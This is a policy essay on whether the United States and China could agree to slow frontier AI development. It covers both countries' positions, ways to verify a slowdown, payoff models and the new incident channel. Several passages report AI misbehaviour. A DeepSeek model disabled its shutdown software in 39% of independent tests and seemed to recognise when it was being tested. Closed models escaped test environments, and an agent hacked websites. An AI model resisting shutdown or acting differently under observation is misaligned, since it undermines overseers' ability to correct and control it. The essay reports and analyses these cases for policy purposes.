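The most alarmed Americans now talk about months or a few years. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei's worst case was six to twelve months away. Chinese scientists with similar fears tend to give later dates or none. Andrew Yao has said that people will be eliminated if they do nothing, but not when, and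 Huang Tiejun expects human-level AI in about 2045. Zeng Yi thinks it may take decades to make a superintelligence safe, so he can favour slowing down now even if nobody builds one for thirty years.

The best-known Western doubters think AI is too weak to be dangerous in this way. Yann LeCun says language models do not understand the physical world, and Gary Marcus thinks faster programming tools are a long way from an AI that improves itself. Gong Ke is instead confident that people can control AI because they build it. He sat on a panel that reportedly agreed recursive self-improvement was already under way. Its moderator, Xue Lan, still did not favour slowing down, even though he said self-improvement was no longer a theoretical possibility, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. A much stronger model would therefore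 be evidence against LeCun's and Marcus's views but not against Gong's, which would be weakened by a model that evaded its makers' control.

LeCun and Gong both compare AI with aircraft but draw different lessons. In 2024 LeCun likened urgent worry about superintelligence to demanding control in 1925 over airliners that would cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it will work. Gong wants strict safety rules for AI now, like those in civil aviation.

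Chinese researchers have begun to publish evidence about evasion. In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua, ran 34 evaluations of a new DeepSeek model, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. This behaviour is far short of loss of control, but an operator could easily forget to give that instruction. Fangcun also found that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. DeepSeek gave the group no money, computing resources or special access, which makes the results more credible than a company's own report.

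### Who may set the pace

Americans disagree about who should set limits on AI. Amodei wants Congress and public agencies to do it, while Altman and Brockman would start with standards shared by laboratories. According to Qi, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies can regulate themselves. The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would take the decision about the most powerful systems away from companies altogether.

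Laboratories may not be legally free to agree on a pace, even if they want to. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* explains that an agreement among competitors to slow down could count as a cartel, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. A law would remove that risk, but it would also give the companies a chance to influence the rules. David Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which a company gets rules written to suit itself. The economist Alex Tabarrok answered that real capture takes years and happens mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and most of them distrust the industry.

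Gong shares Sacks's suspicion of powerful company heads and would leave the pace of AI development to evidence and market forces. He is fairly close to Johnson, except that he also wants compulsory incident reports. Markets are good at punishing chatbots that give bad answers but much worse at punishing risky training runs, because customers cannot see those runs and most of the people they endanger are not customers.

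Chinese officials put more weight on the United Nations. Xi has urged it to take a leading role in regulating AI, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. The case for this is that an accident could harm people in every country, though most have no frontier laboratory. China Daily made a narrower version of this argument in September, writing that a global framework without China "is not quite global", as The Straits Times reported. The case against is that the UN works slowly and cannot enter a laboratory without the permission of the government concerned. A leading role for the UN would also serve China's interests, since China has far more influence there than it would in a club of democracies.

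Beijing probably does not want the UN to decide how fast Chinese laboratories work. The Bulgarian news site Vesti describes the Chinese government as applying strict rules at home but unwilling to accept outside limits on development. *China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026) calls mainly for compatible rules, so that companies do not face conflicting standards in different countries or have to prove the same thing twice. Washington has been no more willing to let others decide. On this question the two governments are closer to each other than to the campaigners who want an international limit.

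### What counts as AI safety

"AI safety" covers more in Chinese official use than in most Western arguments about superintelligence. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security and ideological stability as well as critical infrastructure, according to Vesti. DigiChina highlighted an essay that the Party's leading theoretical journal published the day before Xi's speech in July. The essay suggested a broad idea of human control that includes preserving people's own judgement and power.

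Chinese safety tests cover a similarly broad range of concerns. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found few signs that the association tested models itself, but some of its members did. They tested, for example, whether a model might help someone make dangerous chemicals and whether its answers might harm China's national image.

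A broad definition of safety has some merit. False reports could cause panic in any country, and people who let machines think for them may lose some control even if no model rebels. But if the government decides what threatens political security, a model that accurately describes an official's mistakes can count as unsafe. A company could also spend its safety budget on keeping its chatbot from criticizing the Party and neglect more dangerous faults. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a newsletter account of visits in May 2026, reports that DeepSeek's models had become visibly more guarded on political subjects since the leadership embraced the company. A later DeepSeek model nevertheless disabled its shutdown software.

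Western use of the word "safety" varies more than the superintelligence debate suggests. Some national safety institutes work mainly on privacy, bias and harmful content. The American institute has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Comparing safety spending or scores between countries therefore requires checking which risks each figure covers.

Chinese speakers also put much more stress on unequal access. Xiao wrote that for many poorer countries, uses of AI in health, education and farming are more immediate than debates about governing frontier models. She cited a UN scientific panel's view that the divide is increasingly between countries that can shape AI's future and those that cannot. This is a real objection to a pause that freezes the present distribution of ability, but a weaker one to a pause at the frontier that lets people elsewhere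 keep adopting existing models. Fair access also would not make a dangerous model controllable.

The argument about access suits Chinese developers, who offer cheap open-weight models and oppose chip controls. One Chinese policy expert told the visitors in May that open source helps the developing world. The expert also reported no worry about its risks, despite having just described concern that individuals could now advance frontier models. The newsletter's writer had separately interviewed 24 people in South-East Asia. Most welcomed cheap AI but did not much care whether it was open or closed, because either way it came from a superpower they could not influence. Only one called open models a benefit to humanity, and that person had extensive ties to Chinese laboratories. The sample is too small to represent the region, but it gives some reason to doubt that poorer countries see Chinese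 openness as Beijing does.

Some Chinese safety researchers defend open models on technical grounds. Dai Jiarun, a Fudan professor and co-founder of the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, called openness "not the fundamental aspect of AI risk" in an article that Fudan University republished. He has a point, since closed models have also escaped their test environments. But a company can't withdraw an open model after an accident, as it could a closed one.

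### How being ahead or behind changes the argument

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay, Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during a conference in Los Angeles, and Huang put him on speakerphone. Trump called the fear of AI taking over a "hoax" and said the United States must beat China. According to Mint, he added that critics of AI were playing into the hands of people who did not want it to succeed, possibly including China. He also told reporters that America was leading and that he wanted "to keep it that way", TechRadar reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought laboratories should answer for what they create, but he too wanted to stay ahead of China. Johnson opposed a moratorium for the same reason.

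The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's proposal on the same day as Trump and called it fearmongering. Chinese state media said it was meant to contain China. Trump warned that resistance to AI might help China, while Global Times warned that a slowdown would help America. Amodei's plan would slow American laboratories and restrict Chinese ones, so both had something to object to. The two governments' responses differed slightly, since Trump rejected a slowdown outright and the ministry only attacked the people calling for one.

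In 2023 the suspicion was instead directed at Chinese supporters of the pause. Eric Schmidt said a pause would benefit China, without accusing any Chinese scientist of bad faith. The plainest accusation came from outside the West. Das, writing for the Indian outlet Firstpost, argued that Chinese supporters might want time to catch up, because China could not get the latest processors and so struggled to match GPT-4. He added that Baidu had just failed to show its chatbot to the public as planned.

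His own examples do not fit this well. The supporters he quoted included an engineering dean in Hong Kong, the Wuhan University researcher Cai Hengjin, and the founder of a start-up that connects household and industrial devices. None of them ran a competitor to OpenAI, and the Chinese companies that competed with it had rejected the letter. The charge against Amodei in 2026 was better supported, because he leads a company with shares to sell and openly asked for measures that would hold Chinese competitors back. In both years, though, the critics inferred a motive from a country's position in the race. Critics can accuse any country this way, by saying that it wants time to catch up if it is behind or protection if it is ahead.

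The race also makes it hard to say when the leader could slow down without falling behind. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, recalls asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be to slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the difficulty is more psychological than technical, because Americans who fear losing keep finding new signs of Chinese strength.

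She examines several of these signs. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so laboratories in both countries train largely on the same Western internet. A few famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

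This is a good answer to people who say that China is about to overtake America. It helps less with Amodei's problem, because he would let American companies slow down only by the amount of their lead, and Qian agrees that the lead is only months. Her evidence suggests that America could safely slow down by that much, but doesn't show that it could safely slow down by years. Chinese officials, meanwhile, hear that America will slow down only when it is far enough ahead. If America cannot say how far that is, Beijing has little reason to regard the chip controls as temporary.

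### What people in Chinese laboratories have said

Western laboratories were divided in 2026. Altman and Musk backed Amodei, and employees of several companies had signed a letter in July. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta distanced himself from Amodei's remarks, and Huang, whose company sells chips to most of the industry, said speed and safety were compatible. CNBC asked Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent about the American statements, and all five declined to comment, according to wallstreet-online's *China ignoriert die KI-Warnungen aus den USA*.

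The Bloomberg report that Mint relayed found that senior executives in China's AI sector had "generally not advocated" slowing down for safety. "Generally" allows for exceptions, but English-language coverage names no head or group of staff at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu or a comparable company who has called for a slowdown. Foreign reporters could easily have missed a post on a Chinese platform or a letter inside a company. The closest to an exception is Huang Tiejun, who signed the 2023 letter but chairs a state-backed laboratory rather than a company.

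Some people in the industry have rejected a slowdown. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that an engineer who worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. Ray Von, who runs the Tencent-backed start-up OpenPie, thought the public debate about AI risk was exaggerated, and said that if the Americans wanted to slow down, "they should just do it". Alex Lu, a consultant, called Anthropic's statements marketing and said Chinese companies care more about making AI useful to businesses. Von thought businesses had gained little from AI so far.

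Some people in these companies are worried. Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He expected it to take over much human work within ten to twenty years and thought technology companies should warn the public, but he did not ask them to slow down. Two months earlier, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had promoted what Amodei would hold back, describing superintelligence as the ultimate goal and self-improving AI as a stage on the way there.

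The visitors in May heard less about superintelligence from the people doing the technical work. Staff at Moonshot told them that AI safety research was "overrated", and that with so little compute they had no need to study the dangers of superintelligence in their own models. One was more worried about jobs than extinction. Elsewhere, a developer said the team's main difficulty was stopping its agent from hacking websites. The team had written its own safety rules and borrowed from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. The companies wanted to make a good impression, so the dismissive remarks about safety were probably sincere, but with only a few conversations to go on, nobody can tell how many colleagues agree.

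Several Chinese developers signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 that largely resembled promises by foreign companies, according to Longterm Wiki. Such commitments do not require companies to slow development. NDTV Profit counted 16 new Chinese models in one month of autumn 2026.

### Campaigning in public

In the United States, people who want limits on AI can hold rallies, fund candidates and lobby Congress. Anthropic alone gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards, according to Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026). The Business Times reported that Democratic victories in the November midterms and public concern about AI had made safety legislation more likely.

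China has no well-known public campaign for a pause. A small one might exist without attracting attention abroad, but a large one would be difficult to run because organisations have to register with the authorities, usually with an official sponsor, and demonstrations need police permission. Chinese people who want a pause have instead signed letters organised abroad, given interviews and advised officials.

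People can still discuss the subject publicly despite these limits. Zeng argued for slowing down in an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, and Fangcun published its criticism of one of the country's most celebrated companies. The government can tolerate a scientist's opinion or a test report much more easily than an organisation that recruits members and makes demands of it. The lack of a campaign is therefore weak evidence of how many people would join one, especially as about a third of respondents in two small Chinese surveys favoured a pause.

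### Why Chinese laboratories have not joined the call

Moonshot's own staff gave their distance from the frontier as the reason. A developer whose models trail the best American ones can assume that the worst dangers will appear in San Francisco first. Mint's *China AI Model Stocks’ $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing*, a Bloomberg report from October 2026, placed the latest models from Z.ai and MiniMax far behind the American leaders on one widely used index. The explanation also fits Meta, which has been trying to catch up and whose head did not want a general slowdown. It does not fit Musk, who supported Amodei even though his own company was chasing the leaders. A lag of some months also offers little protection if DeepSeek's current model already interferes with its own shutdown.

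The companies' commercial position gives them another reason to keep going, because they would find it hard to tell investors that their next model will be late. Chinese models received about 48% of developer requests on the platform OpenRouter in one week of October 2026, compared with 40.3% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). DeepSeek charged as little as 15 cents per million tokens of input, compared with $2 for one of OpenAI's leading models and $4 for one of Anthropic's. Low prices attract users but leave little profit, and Z.ai and MiniMax were losing money. Their combined market value had fallen $150 billion from its peaks. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that text models earned little inside China, which made foreign customers the main source of growth.

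However, the same pressures could make an agreed slowdown attractive. According to UA.News, Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argued that a slower race would suit laboratories because each new model costs so much more than the last. This argument should apply more to a company losing money than to a rich one, if its competitors also slowed down. The commercial explanation is also weaker for DeepSeek, which the Asia Society describes as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model.

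Political limits probably matter more to company heads than to professors. Chinese developers need permits from the internet regulator to offer their models in China. Shares in other Chinese AI companies fell in September 2026 after reports that regulators were investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data security, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms fall on report of DeepSeek, Moonshot probe*. After state media had denounced Amodei's plan, an executive who praised it would have taken a risk for no clear benefit. Amodei, by contrast, could contradict his own president in public and then list his company on the stock exchange two months later. This explains why five companies would decline to comment, but it does not show that any of their heads privately agreed with Amodei.

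Trust in state regulation is the hardest explanation to test. A Chinese executive may see no need to demand limits, because officials will impose them when they see fit. The visitors in May heard that the internet regulator was leaving developers fairly free for the moment, and that companies were doing as much as they could before they got "a tap on the shoulder". That sounds more like an expectation that the freedom will end than like trust, but it would still make a public appeal seem pointless. American executives cannot expect their government to step in while its president calls the danger a hoax, so those who want rules have to persuade voters and Congress. A Chinese executive who wanted the same rules would more likely go to a ministry, and outsiders would not hear about it.

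These explanations lead to different predictions. If distance from the frontier matters most, some Chinese laboratory heads should begin to sound like Amodei once their own models alarm them. Amodei changed his mind in 2026 after seeing what American models could do. If political limits matter most, the head of a Chinese laboratory would not call for a slowdown until Beijing had, even after an accident in that laboratory.

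## Could a slowdown be verified, and would China take part?

China and the United States could slow AI development together only if each could verify what the other was doing and both were willing to take part. In June 2026, Yao Xu and his colleagues at the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance were pessimistic about both verification and willingness, in the same analysis that questioned Anthropic's motives.

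They saw three obstacles to verification: laboratories can train models secretly in private data centres, models change faster than governments negotiate, and there are too many developers for any agreement to cover. They added that Anthropic had admitted in its own report that AI would be harder to verify than nuclear arms.

### Hiding a training run

The Fudan researchers contrasted data centres with missile silos, which inspectors can physically find, but frontier training also needs a lot of equipment. Suppose a training run takes 6 × 10²⁶ operations and a good chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. The run would take about six months with 100,000 chips, but more than 47 years for someone hiding only 1,000. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the 100,000-chip site needs 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on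 average. Its power lines, substations and cooling equipment would show up in satellite photographs.

New chips are also fairly easy to count. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them, so sales records give a rough idea of who has how many. The count is least reliable for China, because some chips are smuggled in and foreigners can only estimate how many Chinese factories make.

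Satellites and electricity bills show that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To tell the two apart, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes building software into each chip that would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of every large training run, detailed enough for an inspector to confirm that the recorded run had produced the parameters in the snapshots. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

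Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden training run used 1% of a country's chips and inspectors checked 300 at random, the chance that at least one had been used in the run would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This only works if the list of chips is complete, so most of the difficulty is in tracking chips through the supply chain.

The two countries would also have to trust the chip. In July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied installing any. Chinese officials would hardly welcome American monitoring software in the chips that run their laboratories, and Americans would distrust a Chinese chip for the same reason. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) therefore suggests supplementing the chip's own monitoring with separate devices attached to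 the chips and with methods that depend on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. It argues that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways, but that many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

Whistleblowers are probably the weakest of these in China, where an engineer who told foreigners about a secret training run could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets. American secrecy is also a problem. The Fudan researchers point out that on 1 May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, to put their AI on classified military networks. The agreements cover the use of finished models, so they do not show that anyone trains frontier models in secret, but it is hard to imagine the Pentagon letting Chinese inspectors check.

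None of these methods detects a new algorithm. If a laboratory found a design that needed only a tenth of the operations, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would finish the run above in six months instead of almost five years. The site would draw about 14 megawatts, similar to many ordinary commercial data centres. Researchers usually need large experiments to find such designs, and inspectors might notice those, but a finished design can be sent by email. A limit on compute would therefore have to fall as algorithms improved, even though inspectors would often be the last to learn of the improvements.

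How easily a slowdown can be verified also depends on what it forbids. A limit on the compute used in a training run restricts the most visible part of AI development. Amodei's waiting period would bar a company from using a new model to develop its successors, which is harder to detect because it happens inside the company and a few hundred chips might be enough for the model to write code for the next one. Inspectors would need access to the laboratory's internal records to check this, so the waiting period suits his resident evaluators better than satellite monitoring. OpenAI's perplexity threshold is no easier for a foreign government to observe.

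### Treaties that take longer than models

Anthropic had cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as a sign that verification could work. The Fudan researchers thought the comparison was poor because AI changes much faster than missiles do. The treaty's history partly supports them, since American and Soviet negotiators first met in 1981 and their governments did not sign it until 1987.

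But the INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including any designed later. Limits on compute, or required safety tests, would cover future AI models in the same way. The treaty also let American inspectors watch the gates of a Soviet missile factory for years, which is a precedent for stationing outsiders permanently at a sensitive site. Less encouragingly, the treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a missile with a forbidden range. The two sides could not agree on whether the missile broke the rules, even though it was a large physical object.

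A treaty can also include a quicker way to change its limits. Under the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, member countries can tighten the timetable for chemicals already on the list without each ratifying a new text. An AI agreement could let a technical committee lower a compute limit in the same way. Neither Beijing nor Washington would want to be outvoted, so if they were the only two members, the committee would probably have to be unanimous, which might make it slow.

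Governments sometimes reach agreements faster after an accident. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states adopted a convention requiring early warning of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. This was a smaller commitment than shutting down reactors, but it shows that the speed of diplomacy depends on how much governments want an agreement.

### Too many developers to cover

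The number of developers matters less if an agreement covers only the few laboratories with enough chips to compete at the frontier. Each government could license its own large data centres, and international inspectors could look for sites missing from its list, roughly as nuclear inspectors check a state's accounts of its nuclear material.

Other countries would have almost no way to detect small-scale work, such as a university using a hundred chips to adapt an open-weight model or test a new training method. This would matter little for a slowdown of a year or two, but a great deal for a ban that had to last decades.

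The Fudan researchers make a stronger case when they say that no institutions exist to verify a slowdown. They found no workable common standard and no independent body to apply one, though groups such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology are developing proposals. They also warned that a company could announce a slowdown and continue in private. Outsiders have had to rely largely on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts of the delays they reported later in 2026. Confirming that a company in San Francisco has stopped training would be even harder for Chinese officials than for Americans.

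### Slow or continue: a table of payoffs

The table shows why this matters. It assumes each government can either slow its laboratories or let them continue. The numbers are invented and show only how each side ranks the results. Higher is better, and China's number comes first in each pair.

| | The United States slows | The United States continues |
|---|---|---|
| **China slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
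| **China continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

China does better by continuing whether the United States slows down (4 rather than 3) or continues (1 rather than 0). The same is true for the United States, so both continue and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing together. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that American laboratories complain of, but between governments. Trust alone does not help, because China would gain by racing ahead even if it were certain that the United States would slow down.

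Fear of the technology can change this. A government that expects the winner of a race to lose control of its own systems will value winning less. If each 4 becomes a 2, China's best response to an American slowdown is to slow down too, so its choice depends on how far it trusts the United States to do so. If p is the probability, in China's view, that the United States will slow down, then slowing is worth 3p to China and continuing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Slowing is better if p is more than one half.

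Verification can help even if the 4 stays at 4. Suppose both have agreed to slow down, inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, and the other country then immediately resumes, so that both get 1. Cheating an honest partner is now worth 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d. Honesty is worth 3, so the temptation disappears once d is more than one third. China must still consider that the United States may cheat. Taking both possibilities together, slowing is worth 3p + d(1 − p), and continuing is worth (4 − 3d)p + (1 − p). Slowing is better if

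p > (1 − d) / (2d)

| Chance of catching a cheat | Trust needed before slowing is the better choice |
|---|---|
| One third or less | No amount is enough |
| 50% | More than 50% |
| 80% | More than 12.5% |
| 95% | More than 2.6% |

Good inspection can therefore replace a great deal of trust. But the calculation optimistically assumes that inspectors catch a cheating country before it gains anything. If they took a year to catch it, the country would keep the progress it had made, while its partner would have lost a year of development.

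However, verification cannot make up for bad terms. If American chip controls stayed in place during the slowdown, China might expect to fall further behind and value slowing together at only 1, no more than the race. Cheating is worth at least 1 even under perfect inspection, so China would have no positive reason to slow down. Chinese critics described Amodei's September plan in roughly this way.

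### Refusing one plan or any plan

The Chinese objections to that plan are therefore poor evidence of how Beijing would answer a reciprocal offer. A Chinese official could reject a slowdown that came with chip controls and still accept equal limits with equal inspection. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, for example, said in September 2026 that Amodei was partly protecting his company's advantage, but in April 2025, MIRI notes, she had argued that the two countries should build trust and work together to "address the existential risks of AI".

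That quotation comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's July 2026 collection of Chinese statements. The institute campaigns for an international halt, so it had good reason to select the most encouraging ones. Several still matter because senior officials made them in formal settings. In 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that governments must make sure "mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". That October, China's Global AI Governance Initiative supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore.

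Zhang's stop button is close to what Anthropic requested in June 2026, a way to stop later if necessary. He made the remark three years earlier, when American laboratories were far ahead, so China gave up little by it. He also did not say who would press the button or when. None of the official statements that MIRI collected asks for slower development, and MIRI would surely have included any it found. The collection is good evidence that China will talk about common rules, but much weaker evidence that it would accept a limit on its own laboratories.

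China's record on weapons is a better guide to its behaviour, and it is mixed. China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, which opened its chemical industry to international inspection, so it does not object in principle to foreign inspectors, at least where everyone accepts the same ones. But it has long refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons with the United States and Russia, which have far more. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) repeated in November that three-way nuclear negotiations would be "neither fair nor realistic" at this stage. If Beijing sees AI the same way, it will want to catch up before it negotiates limits. The gap in AI is a matter of months, though, so this objection could lose its force sooner than it would for nuclear weapons.

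Some proposals for cooperation would not require either country to slow its own laboratories. Wong (2026), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, wants a joint committee of officials and outside experts to draw up and update indicators of existential risk, including tests for AI agents that seek power or work against people. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, Wong also suggests that the two governments jointly track dangerous AI agents built by terrorists or hostile third states. The joint tests would be useful to a later agreement, because the two governments cannot limit dangerous capabilities until they measure them in the same way.

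### Targets, chips and official caution

China's national targets are a reason to doubt that it would take part. Its 2017 AI plan, which MIRI cites as the earliest sign of China's willingness to cooperate on governance, also set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, added targets for smart devices and AI agents to exceed a penetration rate of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

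The 2025 targets are compatible with a pause in frontier development. China could put existing models into nine-tenths of its factories and offices without training stronger ones, and its companies' low prices would help. The goal of leading the world is harder to reconcile with a slowdown, particularly one that roughly preserves everyone's current position. Chinese leaders can revise a target, but a local official who has promised a new computing centre by 2030 is unlikely to suggest doing so.

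China's effort to make its own chips also suggests that it is preparing for a long competition. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy with a licence, because China was building its own supply. He thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent had an interest in presenting American controls as a success. A country may also want its own chips because foreign governments can cut off imports, so self-sufficiency does not prove that China would refuse an agreement.

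However, it would make an agreement harder to check. When a Chinese company buys chips from Nvidia or rents them in a Malaysian data centre, a foreign company has records of the transaction. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. This may slow them now, but it also pushes them towards domestic chips in data centres in China, where foreign inspectors would have the least information. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for inspection, though Amodei wants to keep them in place while negotiating.

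Official statements don't make clear whether China would take part in a slowdown. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. But at the White House, Xi said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control, and did not mention the pace of AI development.

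The United States might also refuse a slowdown. After the summit Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and in November he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Washington has not made a serious offer of a reciprocal slowdown, so Beijing has never had to answer one.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

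The two governments have agreed on much less. They held their first talks on AI in New York in September 2026, just before Xi's state visit. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent met on 20 September, according to Caixin. Wallstreetcn reported that the Chinese Commerce Ministry said at a briefing that they had discussed AI within the two countries' regular trade consultations. This gave the subject the backing of two powerful officials, but it also tied AI safety to tariffs and left it with people who had many other issues to settle.

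When the visit ended, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, as well as a channel for telling each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November. The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said "in November". Neither announcement mentions a slowdown, limits on training or inspections.

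The names differ because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general. The White House said Xi had agreed to use it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. An "SI incident" could not happen yet if "superintelligence" is meant in its usual sense.

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the first sign of what the dialogue might do. The new restrictions on remote access came six days later, three days before the leaders met. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to them.

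Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" on the safety risks of AI, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", a change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) pointed out that he gave no details of the guardrails or of when negotiations would start. At the same press conference Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage the risks together while it kept its lead.

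Bessent also said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The agreement extends an understanding that Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024 about control of nuclear weapons. Both are easy to accept partly because no outsider can check them. A foreign inspector can count chips but cannot see whether an officer thought about a machine's recommendation before acting on it.

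The November round of the dialogue does not seem to have happened. Free Press Journal, which relayed the South China Morning Post's report on the Hong Kong forum in early December, called the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Lower-ranking officials may have met without announcing it, and the two presidents did talk about AI. They expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

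### What counts as an incident

Gong Ke made the most practical suggestion at the Hong Kong forum. He said the two governments should put the incident channel into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents each must report. Aviation, his model for AI safety, has worked this way for decades. Its international rules define an accident mainly by deaths, serious injuries and major damage to the aircraft, with a separate category for incidents that could have made flying less safe.

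For AI, the second category would be the harder one. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 damaged a company but killed nobody, so a rule based on deaths would have missed it. A rule covering every sign of disobedience would include the DeepSeek model that disabled its shutdown software in a test. But laboratories often see odd behaviour in tests, and if they reported all of it, officials would soon stop reading the reports. Chinese officials also count threats to political stability among the risks of AI, and Washington would not want reports of chatbots making offensive remarks. A narrower rule might cover any AI system that leaves its permitted environment and reaches other people's computers.

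The reports could affect the trust that a slowdown requires, though they would not themselves slow anyone down. If a government reports an embarrassing failure before the other side discovers it, that is some evidence that it would also be honest about a secret training run. The channel would also have to work when relations are tense. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that Beijing had declined its request for a call with China's defence minister.
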